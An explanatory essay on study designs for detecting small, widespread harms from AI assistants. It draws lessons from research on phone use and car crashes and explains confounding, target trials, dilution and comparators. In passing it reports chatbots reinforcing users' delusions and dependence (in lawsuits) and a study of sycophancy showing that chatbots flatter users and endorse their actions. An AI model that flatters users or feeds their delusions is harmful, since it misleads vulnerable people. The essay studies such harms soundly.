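# Detecting diffuse harms from AI assistants: study designs and the lessons of phone-related crash risk

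## What a diffuse harm is and why it is hard to see

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI product for the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some of the harm that people attribute to assistants is easy to see, as when a user talks to one for weeks, the conversation reinforces a delusion, the user dies, and relatives find the transcript. Other harm would leave no such evidence. If each of a billion conversations raised somebody's risk of a serious injury by one in a million, about a thousand more people would be seriously injured, and every transcript could look ordinary.

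The visible cases have reached the courts. Plaintiffs in the United States have sued OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). They say that the companies' chatbots fed users' delusions, made people emotionally dependent or played a part in several deaths. The thousand extra injuries, by contrast, would be a diffuse harm, which adds a small risk or loss to each of very many uses. Researchers can therefore see it only by comparing groups or periods.

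Nobody yet knows how much diffuse harm assistants do, if they do any. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harm that AI-made text, images and video might do to public information. Nine claimed to measure an impact, all with one-off laboratory studies. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that epidemiology, the study of health and disease in whole populations, has settled methods for tobacco and air pollution but none for AI.

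A billion conversations is a realistic number. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across ChatGPT and the company's other products. The number of distinct people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a study by OpenAI staff and academics, which explains that someone who has two accounts or deletes browser cookies can be counted twice. OpenAI's published message count is older. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported over half a billion users and more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If a typical conversation ran to ten messages, which is a guess, ChatGPT's users were having a billion conversations every four days.

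Much of this use concerns health and mood. In a survey of 2,028 people in the United Kingdom, 33% said they had used assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have it, so exposure also grows with time.

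### The basic measures, in one table

The arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented town of 100,000 adults over one year. The exposure (the contact whose effect is in question) is asking an assistant about a physical symptom at least once. The outcome (the event that the exposure may change) is an emergency hospital admission that earlier treatment of the illness would usually have prevented.

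| | Admitted | Not admitted | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked an assistant | 120 | 19,880 | 20,000 | 0.60% |
| Did not ask | 400 | 79,600 | 80,000 | 0.50% |
| Whole town | 520 | 99,480 | 100,000 | 0.52% |

The relative risk is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Here that is 0.60 percent divided by 0.50 percent, or 1.2. The 20,000 users would have had 100 admissions at the non-users' rate, but they had 120, which is 20 more.

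Researchers often cannot count a whole town, but they can ask the 520 people in the hospital whether they had consulted an assistant beforehand, and put the same question to a sample of people who stayed well. They cannot calculate risks from the answers, because they chose how many well people to interview, but they can calculate the odds of exposure in each group. Those odds were 120 to 400, or 0.30, among the people admitted, and 19,880 to 79,600, or just under 0.25, among those who stayed well. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.20, the same as the relative risk. Researchers can also compare people with themselves at another time, as in much of the work on phones and driving. The odds ratio stays this close to the relative risk only while the outcome is rare. With risks of 60% and 50%, the relative risk would still be 1.2 but the odds ratio would be 1.5, and a reader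 who confused the two would mistake a 20% increase in risk for a 50% increase.

Twenty extra admissions could also be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the town's relative risk, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, is 0.98 to 1.47. The counts are therefore consistent with no effect, and about equally consistent with a 40% higher risk. Pooling ten towns with the same proportions would narrow the interval to 1.13 to 1.28.

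### Why complaints, court cases and national totals miss it

People complain about the assistant only if they suspect it, and most of the twenty extra patients would not. Each of them read that a pain was probably muscular and waited two days longer than they otherwise would have, but people wait two days for many reasons. Their doctors would be no more likely to suspect the assistant. Lai and colleagues note that when patients diagnose themselves with AI, the diagnosis may exist only as the reply on the screen, and patients may be unable to confirm later that AI informed their choice. Incident reports also don't include a count of the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

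An American civil court generally asks whether the defendant's product more likely than not caused the individual plaintiff's injury. If the assistant caused the whole excess in the table, then 20 of the 120 admissions among users are extra. If the court knows nothing else about an admitted user, the chance that the assistant made the difference is about one in six (higher if the assistant also kept some other users out of hospital). By this reasoning, the chance exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2. A transcript can change the odds in a particular case, which is presumably why the lawsuits so far concern long and disturbing conversations. If 20 people with unremarkable transcripts sued, a court that applied the standard correctly would rule against all of them.

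A diffuse harm can be hard to see even in national totals, which include every extra admission. The reason is dilution, the shrinking of an effect in population totals because only a small share of people or time is exposed. In the town, users' risk went up by 20%, but only a fifth of residents are users, so total admissions went up by 4%, from 500 to 520. Chance alone moves a yearly count of 500 by about 22 in either direction (roughly its square root). Chance hardly matters in a country three thousand times the size, where there would be 60,000 extra admissions and a random variation of about 1,200. But an ageing population, a bad winter or a new rule for coding admissions can also move a national total by 4%, so an analyst who saw the rise would have several possible explanations. Lai and colleagues make the same complaint about AI's effects in general. They say that changes are hard to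 trace to their cause because people add the technology to processes that were already complicated, and that for many of those processes nobody measured the starting point.

### What would have happened otherwise

So far, the relative risk of 1.2 only describes a difference between two groups. To show that using an assistant caused the difference, we would have to compare what happened to the 20,000 users with what would have happened to the same people, in the same year, if they had not asked an assistant. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so the study uses the 80,000 non-users in its place. Its causal estimate is only as accurate as the match between the non-users' risk and the risk the users would have had without an assistant.

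The counterfactual also depends on the comparator, meaning what the person would otherwise have done or used. Someone without an assistant might have phoned a nurse, searched the web, or done nothing. The same answer could be harmful compared with the nurse's advice and beneficial compared with doing nothing. The excess of 20 is also a net figure. It would be the same if the assistant caused 20 hospital admissions and prevented none, or caused 60 and prevented 40. For the same reason, a relative risk of exactly 1 would not prove that an assistant had no effect on anyone.

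The non-users can be a bad substitute because of confounding, a mixing of effects that arises when something else influences both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose that people with a chronic illness are admitted at a rate of 12 per 1,000 and everyone else at 4 per 1,000, whether or not they use an assistant. Suppose also that the chronically ill make up a quarter of the users but only an eighth of the non-users, since they have more symptoms to ask about. Then the 5,000 ill users have 60 admissions and the 15,000 healthy users have another 60, for a total of 120. Among the non-users, the 10,000 ill people have 120 admissions and the 70,000 healthy people have 280, for a total of 400. These are the counts in the table, even though the assistant has no effect on admissions in this example. Adding data from ten more towns would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still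 be wrong.

Confounding can hide a real harm as well as create the appearance of one. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, Parikh and colleagues found that 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Less educated people also have worse health on average. In a raw comparison, AI users would therefore start with a health advantage over non-users, which could hide a real injury from the assistant. Researchers can adjust for education because surveys record it, but it is harder to adjust for unrecorded traits such as temperament.

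Another problem is reverse causation, in which the early stage of the outcome leads to the exposure. In the invented town, a person asks an assistant about the first pain of an inflamed appendix and is in hospital the next day. Reverse causation may be the hardest problem for studies of mental health. Parikh and colleagues, who outline a study of chatbot use and depression among 13- to 17-year-olds, warn that adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support. A study could therefore find far more depression among heavy users even if every conversation had done them some good.

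The companies' own records do not solve any of these problems. A usage log contains only the top row of the table, because it leaves out people who never use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from cigarette buyers.

### Phones and crashes as a test case

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to establish how much using a phone raises a driver's risk of a crash, and their work is an unusually good precedent for studying diffuse harms from assistants. Mobile phones went from rare to common within about two decades, so phone use spread faster than evidence about the risk. ChatGPT has spread even faster, passing one billion active users less than four years after its launch, as CTV News reported in July 2026. A call lasts minutes, and the phone company records when it began. A crash has a date and usually an approximate time. Phones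 are also useful to drivers, who use them to call for help and tell people they will be late. A ban would take away these benefits, so the size of the risk matters. Assistants are useful too. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Finally, the dispute over phones has lasted long enough to show which methods proved reliable. Researchers still dispute an estimate from the 1990s that a call multiplies the risk of a crash about fourfold.

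The first difference from phone-related crashes is that many of the suspected harms of assistants are slow and have no exact date. A growing dependence on a chatbot, a loss of skill or a drift into delusion has no moment of impact, so an investigator cannot examine the ten minutes before it. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of how to monitor conversations for psychological danger, treats such harm as dependent on the particular user and the whole course of the conversations, which judging one reply at a time will not capture. Parikh and colleagues object on similar grounds to short experiments with AI, which they liken to studying diet by measuring a single meal. The study they sketch follows exposure over twelve months, and its outcome is a first episode of depression.

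Exposure to an assistant is also less stable than exposure to phone calls. Most calls affect a driver's attention in similar ways, whereas an assistant adapts to each user, and its maker can replace the underlying model halfway through a study. Two people who both "used a chatbot daily" in 2026 may have had very different exposures. It is also harder to decide what to compare the exposure with. A driver who puts the phone down is still driving, but a lonely person who closes the chat window may call a friend or sit alone, and the assistant's effect depends on which of these it replaces.

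Some harms from assistants happen at an identifiable time. A person might ask about a medicine, take the wrong dose because of the answer and reach an emergency department the same night. The harm closely follows the conversation, as a crash can closely follow a phone call, so the methods used to study phone-related crashes should carry over with few changes. They will not carry over as easily to a depression that builds up over a year, because investigators have to follow people for as long as the harm takes to develop.

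## Stating the causal question

No study can answer "Do AI assistants harm people?" because the question doesn't specify which people, how they use the assistant, what they would have done without it, which harm, or how soon the harm would appear.

"Are phones dangerous in cars?" is too vague for data to answer. Data could answer a more specific question: among adults who are already driving, how much does a hand-held call change the chance of a crash within ten minutes, compared with driving on without one? Changing the comparison would make this a different question. Someone who suspects that conversation itself is the distraction would compare the call with talking to a passenger. A legislator who wants to ban hand-held phones needs a comparison with hands-free calls, because many drivers would switch to those.

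*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a template for checking causal claims, which is roughly: assigning people in [population] to [type of AI access] changed [outcome] by [amount], compared with [alternative], over [period]. A claim that doesn't fit this template usually goes beyond its evidence.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) specified every part of their causal question in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, with a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The result applies to regular users who would stop for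 $40 a week, and may not hold for teenagers or people who open ChatGPT once a month.

### The target trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the exposure by chance and have to write a protocol before they recruit anyone. Researchers who work with existing records can skip that step. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) ask them to first write the protocol for a target trial, the randomised trial they would run if they could, and then to imitate it with the records they have. The protocol has seven parts: who is eligible, which courses of action the trial compares, how it assigns people to them, when follow-up starts and ends, the outcome, the effect of interest and the plan of analysis.

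In the target trial for phone calls, researchers would wait until a person was driving, then randomly either put a call through or hold it back. No ethics committee would approve this trial, but describing it helps researchers choose a valid comparison. Everyone in the trial is driving, so a researcher working from phone bills should not compare a driver's call with an hour when the same person was asleep.

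A trial can estimate two effects, so researchers have to decide which one is the "effect of interest". One is the effect of being assigned to a course of action, whether or not people stick to it, and the other is the effect of sticking to it. A school considering buying every pupil an assistant needs to know the effect of assignment, since some pupils will ignore theirs. A pupil deciding whether to use one every day needs to know the effect of doing so.

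Researchers most often make mistakes in choosing time zero, the moment when follow-up begins. In a trial, people become eligible, are assigned to a group and enter follow-up at almost the same moment, but a researcher using records has to choose these moments afterwards. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had an avoidable bias from misaligned timing.

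The main example is hormone therapy after menopause. An observational study compared women already taking hormones with women who were not, and found less heart disease among the users. A later randomised trial found that starting hormones raised the risk. Other researchers then reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who were just starting hormones with women who did not start, and found a similar increase. The original group of users had left out many women whom the hormones had harmed early on, because those women had already stopped taking them, fallen ill or died.

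A study of people who have used an assistant for a year could go wrong in the same way, because it would miss anyone who had a frightening conversation in the first week and deleted the app. Following people from their first use avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of starting to use an assistant. Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. In their trial, going without AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

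The target trial framework addresses problems of study design but not limitations of the data, as Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*. If nobody recorded how lonely people were before they began using a chatbot, even a perfect protocol will not remove confounding by loneliness. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because no one can recreate random assignment from records.

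A more basic objection is that this way of thinking rules out good questions. Some of its defenders argue that "the effect of obesity on deaths" is ill defined, because losing weight through exercise and losing it through liposuction could affect survival differently. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, reply that this would limit epidemiologists to studying interventions rather than causes. Emotional dependence on an assistant raises the same difficulty. A user might become less dependent through therapy, a new friend or a daily time limit, with different results. It seems reasonable to investigate dependence as a cause before anyone has a remedy in mind, but to estimate how much harm a time limit would prevent, researchers have to study time limits specifically.

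### Exposure that people do not choose

The exposure discussed so far is something a person does, which Parikh and colleagues call personal exposure. They use "ambient exposure", a term from air pollution research, for AI that reaches people whether they choose it or not. A person who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an insurer that uses AI to judge claims, or a social media feed that an algorithm arranges. With assistants, ambient exposure is often second-hand, as when a doctor uses one to draft advice or a cousin passes on an assistant's answer about a rash. The two kinds of exposure can be hard to separate. Parikh and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses to scroll through health posts that an algorithm has selected.

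The distinction matters because a comparison of users with non-users misses any harm that affects both groups equally. In the same invented town of 100,000 adults, 20,000 ask an assistant about symptoms. If assistants did not exist, each adult's risk of a preventable emergency admission would be 0.50%. Direct use adds 0.10 percentage points to users' risk, and second-hand advice adds 0.05 points to everyone's, so users have a risk of 0.65% and non-users 0.55%. A researcher who compares the two groups finds the 20 extra admissions from direct use but misses the 50 from second-hand advice.

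To find those 50, the researcher needs a place or period with less ambient exposure. Pollution researchers can compare a smoky city with a clean one, but a new AI model can reach users in every city on the same day. Useful comparisons are therefore more likely to come from differences in laws, company policies or when institutions adopted the technology.

Ambient exposure also breaks an assumption behind the usual definition of an effect. Y(1) is what would happen to a person who used the assistant, and Y(0) is what would happen to the same person without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) explain in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* that this notation assumes Y(1) doesn't depend on what other people do or on which version of the treatment the person gets.

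Interference, in which one person's exposure changes another person's outcome, violates the first condition. A driver on the phone can hit a cyclist who has no phone, and a study that counted only injuries to phone users would miss that injury. With assistants, a teenager's friends might confide in chatbots and have less time for her. Her Y(0), the year she would have without an assistant, would then be worse because of her friends' chatbot use.

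The causal question then splits into two. One is how much a person's own use of assistants changes that person's outcome if everyone else's use stays the same. The other is how outcomes would differ between everyone using assistants and nobody using them. A parent may want to know the first and a government the second. A trial that randomises individuals within one school can get both wrong, because pupils with access can affect those without it. The trial guidelines therefore recommend randomising whole groups within which the effects spread, such as classes or teams.

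*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) studies online platforms where humans mix with AI accounts and nobody knows for certain which is which. Its method gives each account a probability of being human, compares groups with different proportions of likely humans and different amounts of treatment, and estimates the effect on the humans alone of treating everyone. The method recovered the correct effect in a simulation where language models played both the humans and the bots. Nobody yet knows how well it would work with real people, who also talk to one another offline.

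### When the product changes during the study

The second condition fails whenever a company replaces its model. VanderWeele and Hernan use the example of surgeons of unequal skill. A researcher can study one surgeon, treat each surgeon as a separate treatment, or estimate the average effect over the surgeons patients would actually get. The average is the most useful for a patient who cannot choose the surgeon. Likewise, an average over models is the most useful for someone who opens an app and gets whichever model the company supplies.

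The average effect across versions of an assistant depends on the share of users who have each version. Suppose one version causes 30 extra hospital admissions per 100,000 users and its successor prevents 10. If half the users have each version, the average is 10 extra admissions per 100,000. If nine tenths have the successor, the average is 6 fewer, even though neither version's effect has changed.

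Versions of the same assistant can differ widely. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested how language models judge scientific papers. Given the same papers and instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the instructions or the surrounding software moved any one model's figure by at most 25 points, while the gap between the two versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. A study of "asking Claude about your paper" that ran across the change from one version to the other would have averaged two different treatments. Judging papers is a narrow task, though, and versions might differ less in how they talk to a lonely user.

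Researchers can ask for a particular version by name, but that only partly solves the problem. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes product drift, in which the company puts a different model behind the same name, from version drift, in which the model stays the same but the company changes how it delivers it. In either case, an earlier result can go out of date without any sign that it has. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives an example of version drift. With the same model identifier and low effort requested, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. The paper recommends recording the date of every test and repeating a few standard prompts to catch such changes.

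A protocol can at least specify the product, the dates, the purpose of use, and whether the estimate is for one version or an average across versions, even though it can't list every way a model adapts to its users.

### What the assistant replaces

Researchers can specify all of this and still disagree about whether an assistant does harm, because they compare it with different things. Ben Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the choice of comparator can reverse a chatbot's measured effect, and that the right comparator for judging a chatbot's effect on society is whatever it replaces.

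Tappin's first example is a study in *Science* of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. It found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. But the humans were mostly anonymous Reddit users and advice columnists, and someone who has quarrelled with a sister is more likely to complain to a husband, who may take their side more readily than a chatbot would. In the study's experiments, people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI became surer that they were right than people who discussed one with an AI that did not flatter. Tappin accepts that this measures the effect of flattery, but it does not measure the effect of discussing a quarrel with a chatbot instead of with the person one would have talked to before chatbots were available.

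The easiest way to test his argument is with an example that uses invented numbers. A thousand people notice a painful, swollen calf after a long flight. Each has a blood clot and should see a doctor within two days. If they ask an assistant, 700 see a doctor in time. The number is 750 if they ask a friend, because friends keep reminding them, 700 if they use a search engine, and 500 if they consult nobody. The assistant therefore gets 50 fewer people to a doctor in time than a friend would, the same number as a search engine, and 200 more than if they had consulted nobody.

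The effect of introducing the assistant depends on how many people it draws from each alternative. If 20% would have asked a friend, 50% would have searched and 30% would have done nothing, 650 would have gone without it, so it helps 50 people on balance. If 80% would have asked a friend and the rest would have searched, 740 would have gone, and it does net harm to 40. (This assumes that all three groups respond to the assistant in the same way, which is doubtful.)

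The experiments Tappin collects follow a similar pattern. In a study of beliefs about crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT were better informed afterward than people who looked nothing up, and about as well informed as people who searched the internet. In another, fifteen minutes with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reduced loneliness about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while YouTube and sitting alone did not reduce it. The study did not compare GPT-3 with friends or family.

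There is some evidence that assistants replace such people. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7% of the written answers from the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to other people for help or company that the participants would otherwise have sought from AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used chatbots more intensively for company spent less time with others in person and, in turn, reported lower well-being. This is only an association, and people may turn to chatbots because their friends have drifted away.

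Tappin concedes that nobody has a good account of what chatbots replace, for whom and how often. Digital records don't show the phone call someone would have made without a chatbot, and people are poor at remembering what they would have done. The gap also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin could not find a baseline for "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines.

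I would add a difficulty that comes from interference.

As more people adopt assistants, the alternatives to using one change. Tappin notes that the friend you would have called may be busy with an assistant. Using an assistant could then look harmless compared with spending the evening alone, even though assistants are part of the reason you would be alone.

The argument also leaves open what a company owes to someone whom a safer assistant would have helped. Suppose that a feasible redesign would send 900 of the thousand travellers to a doctor in time. The existing assistant gets 200 more people there than doing nothing would, but 200 fewer than the redesign would. Someone deciding whether the public is better off with the product needs to compare it with the alternatives that people really have, while a company deciding what to release next needs to compare it with the redesign. The product's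 benefit over those alternatives does not excuse its shortfall against the redesign.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) finds relatively little work on the effect of using a chatbot compared with abstaining. Researchers have more often compared one chatbot design with another. The paper cites a 2025 randomised trial that compared text with voice but had no group that abstained.

### Matching the design to the timing of the harm

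Once the question is complete, the delay between exposure and outcome narrows the choice of design. A case-crossover study compares a person's exposure just before an event with the same person's exposure at another time. This works well for effects that appear quickly and fade, but poorly for slow ones, because last month's conversations may still be affecting the person at the comparison time. Slow harms need comparisons between different people. Natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the outcome changes the exposure, can be used to study effects with a range of delays, depending on how long the change lasts.

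| Harm | Example | Usual delay | Suitable designs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | A user takes a dangerous dose after asking about a medicine | Hours | Case-crossover study; natural experiment with a service failure | The crisis may have prompted the conversation |
| Wrong decision | A patient stops taking a prescribed drug | Days to weeks | Randomised trial of different assistant behaviour; natural experiment with a change in the product | Medical records rarely mention the assistant |
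| Dependence or lost skill | A student can no longer plan an essay alone | Months | Follow-up of new users; long randomised trial | People drop out and the model changes |
| Effect on non-users | A teenager's friends have less time for her | Days to years | Trial that randomises whole groups; comparison of places that adopt at different times | Few groups remain unexposed |

The rows are a starting point, since one worry can belong in two of them. A delusion may build up over months and then lead to a crisis within an hour. A case-crossover study could test whether the last conversation set off the crisis, but not whether the earlier months of conversations had made the person vulnerable.

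### From a vague worry to a complete question

"Chatbots are making teenagers depressed" is a common worry and a hard one to study. Parikh and colleagues' outline of a study supplies an age range, a twelve-month exposure and an outcome, but no explicit comparator. One way to complete it as a target trial is this:

| Part of the protocol | Choice |
|---|---|
| Who | 13- to 17-year-olds who use an assistant for schoolwork, have never had a diagnosis of depression, score below 11 on the PHQ-A (a depression questionnaire for adolescents), and have not confided in an assistant in the past six months |
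| Courses of action | Start talking to the assistant about feelings at least weekly and continue for a year, or keep it for schoolwork |
| Assignment | By chance in the target trial; in real records, adjustment for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships |
| Follow-up | From the start of the chosen course until a first depressive episode, loss of contact or twelve months |
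| Outcome | A PHQ-A score of 11 or more, or a clinical diagnosis |
| Effect of interest | The effect of starting, and separately the effect of keeping it up |
| Analysis | Difference in twelve-month risk, with the dates of model changes recorded |

To reduce confounding, the study compares two groups that both already use an assistant. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding may be especially serious when researchers compare a treatment with no treatment, and teenagers who never use an assistant probably differ in many ways from those who confide in one. However, the study cannot detect any harm from schoolwork use, because both groups use the assistant for schoolwork.

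Time zero is also hard to set, because a teenager who never confides in the assistant has no starting date. Hernán and Robins solve this by imitating a series of trials. Each month, the researchers take everyone eligible, follow them from the same date, and compare those who start confiding that month with those who do not. Measuring PHQ-A scores again at the start of each trial would let the researchers exclude teenagers who were already depressed. This would not remove reverse causation entirely, since a teenager with a score of 9 may start confiding because they are getting worse.

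Data could answer the following question: among 13- to 17-year-olds who use an assistant for schoolwork and are not depressed, how much does starting to confide in it every week, instead of using it only for schoolwork, change the chance of a first depressive episode within a year? A parent whose child would otherwise talk to a friend needs a different comparator, and so does a company that could make the assistant encourage teenagers to talk to friends. Both would have to change the second row of the table and then check whether the other rows still fit.

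## Checking whether a harm of a given size would show

Before gathering records, an investigator can calculate how much a suspected harm would change the figures and compare that with how much they vary anyway. The calculation takes a few minutes and can prevent years of work on data that could never have shown whether the harm exists.

### The dilution formula

Let b be the share of people or time exposed and x the relative risk, and set the average risk without the exposure at 1. The unexposed share contributes 1 − b to the new average and the exposed share contributes bx, which add up to 1 + b(x − 1). The exposure therefore raises the population total by a fraction b(x − 1). In the invented town, a fifth of the residents used an assistant and their relative risk was 1.2, so admissions rose by 0.2 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.04, or 4%.

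*Driving under the (Cellular) Influence* (Bhargava and Pathania, 2013) takes the exposed share from a national roadside survey, which estimated that 7.8% of American drivers were on a phone at any given moment between 2002 and 2005. If a call multiplies the risk of a crash by 4.3, as a 1997 study of Toronto drivers estimated, phones should have increased crashes by 0.078 × (4.3 − 1), or about 26%. In 2005 alone, when the share had reached 10%, the increase should have been 33%.

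If phones raise the number of crashes by 26%, they cause about a fifth of all crashes, because 26 of every 126 would not have happened without them. Insurance Journal's *How Cell Phone Use While Driving Is Changing* (2019) gives a smaller estimate for handling a phone, as opposed to talking on one. If 3.4% of drivers are handling a phone at any moment and their risk of a fatal crash is 66% higher, deaths rise by 2.2%. That would be more than 800 of the roughly 37,000 road deaths in the United States in 2017.

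The formula gives badly wrong results if b includes people who aren't exposed to the risk at the time. About 71% of Americans owned a mobile phone in 2005, but a phone distracts drivers only when it is in use. Putting 71% into the formula would predict that crashes had more than tripled. With assistants, b depends on how long the effect of a conversation lasts. If half the population asks a medical question once a week, and a bad answer can do harm only on the day someone reads it, then b is one seventh of a half, or about 7%. Strictly, b is the exposed group's share of the events that would have happened anyway, so it should be larger if the people exposed were already at higher risk than others.

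Turning the formula round shows what a total can reveal. To raise a total by 5%, the relative risk has to be 1 + 0.05/b:

| Share exposed | Relative risk needed to raise the total by 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 51 |

National figures could therefore show a fairly weak effect of something half the population does, but they would miss almost any effect of something one person in a thousand does.

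### Why falling crash rates did not settle the question

A rise of 26% should be visible, yet American crash rates per mile fell substantially between 1988 and 2005 while phone ownership soared. The average subscriber's use also grew, from 140 minutes a month in 1993 to 740. Opponents of phone bans emphasized such figures. EHS Today's *Cell phones and Accidents* reports a similar argument from the Canada Safety Council, that the number of Canadian subscribers more than quintupled after 1994 while road deaths fell by 10%. Researchers who believed that phones were dangerous were also puzzled. Charles Farmer, a statistician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), asked in the institute's *Searching for answers to the problem of distracted driving* (2014), "Why is a distracting behavior not increasing crash rates?"

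The formula compares crashes with what they would have been in the same year without phones, whereas the trend compares them with an earlier year, and much else changed in between. Bhargava and Pathania attribute much of the fall to safety devices and less drunk driving, and part of a brief rise in the mid-1990s to looser speed limits. Suppose these other changes alone would have cut the crash rate by 30%. If phones then added 26%, the rate would end at 0.70 × 1.26, or 88% of its original level, which is a 12% fall. The trend would look the same if phones had no effect and the other changes cut the rate by only 12%. We can't tell from the trend which explanation is right, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without phones.

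The crash rate fell, so the larger estimate of 26% can be right only if other changes would have cut the rate by more than a fifth on their own.

The predicted rise might also be too large because of when drivers use their phones and what they would otherwise be doing. IIHS found that drivers were more likely to use their phones while stopped. If they also make calls when the road is easy, and the risk at those times is half the usual level, about 4% of the crashes that would have happened anyway occur during calls, instead of 7.8%, and the predicted rise drops to 13%. Calls can also replace other distractions. Drivers in the IIHS research spent 12.5% of their time interacting with passengers when they were off the phone, and almost none while talking on it. This replacement would help explain the puzzle only if researchers had measured the relative risk against an undistracted driver. If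 they had measured it against ordinary driving, with its usual distractions, the estimate would already account for the replacement.

IIHS implied in 2005 that more phone use would mean more crashes. In 2014 its president, Adrian Lund, dropped that idea but stood by the studies that had found more crashes during calls.

Even the change in road deaths over a single year can be large enough to hide smaller effects. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety agency, reports yearly changes from 2014 to 2025 that range from a fall of 6.7% to a rise of 10.8%. In seven of the twelve years, deaths changed by more than the 2.2% that handling phones might add in total, and that 2.2% would have built up over many years. Chance alone shifts a count of 37,000 by only about 190, or half a percent, so most of the movement comes from real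 changes in how, when and how much people drive.

### Comparing places that adopted phones at different speeds

An obvious improvement is to compare regions. If phones cause crashes, crash rates should have risen more, or fallen less, where phone ownership grew fastest. Anything that affects the whole country equally should cancel out.

Kolko (2009), in *The Effects of Mobile Phones and Hands-Free Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, estimated the effect of mobile phones on traffic deaths using data on American states from 1997 to 2005. His method controls for fixed differences between states, such as Montana's long empty roads, and for national changes from year to year. Bhargava and Pathania read his estimates as implying that mobile phones raised the fatal crash rate by about 16%, with a 95% interval from a 7% fall to a 39% rise. He found a statistically significant link only for crashes in bad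 weather or on wet roads.

The method does not remove changes specific to one state. As a state's residents grow richer, they may buy both phones and safer cars, which would hide a harm. Another state may raise its speed limits just as phone ownership is rising quickly, which would look like a harm from phones. When Bhargava and Pathania repeated Kolko's analysis, the positive link disappeared once they either allowed each region to have its own trend or added earlier years when hardly anyone had a phone.

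They also compared about 60 smaller economic regions in nine states from 1990 to 2005. For all crashes, the estimated effect of ownership was indistinguishable from zero, at −0.0004 with a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) of 0.0014. For fatal crashes across all states, it was 0.002 with a standard error of 0.001. They report this as not significant either, but an estimate about twice its standard error is close to the usual threshold for significance. Allowing for regional trends can also remove part of a real effect of phones along with the confounding, because ownership rose fairly smoothly in most places.

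An earlier study shows how large the confounding can be. In *Car phones and car crashes*, Min and Redelmeier (1998) examined 75 hazardous locations in Toronto, with 3,234 collisions in total, to see whether collisions had increased most between 1984 and 1993 where phone use had grown most. Instead, collisions tended to increase most where estimated phone use had grown least. A protective effect of phones could not explain so strong a pattern, even under extreme assumptions, so something else about the locations must have produced it. Min and Redelmeier concluded that any effect of phones is small compared with the biases of this kind of study, and that the industry's use of such comparisons to defend phones could mislead. Redelmeier had an interest in that conclusion because he had co-written the study that produced the 4.3 estimate, but the argument does not depend on that estimate.

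### The same check for an assistant

If severe poisoning from a medicine happens to 12 in every 100,000 people each year, a country of 60 million has 7,200 cases a year. If 10% of the population then starts asking an assistant about medicines, and this raises their risk by 30%, the national total rises by 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, which is 216 more cases a year.

A yearly count of 7,200 has a standard deviation of about 85 from chance alone. The extra 216 events are about two and a half times that, so they would stand out if the analyst knew exactly how many events to expect. But the analyst has to estimate that number from earlier years, which also vary by chance. If the comparison is with a single earlier year, the standard deviation of the difference is about 121, and 216 is less than twice that.

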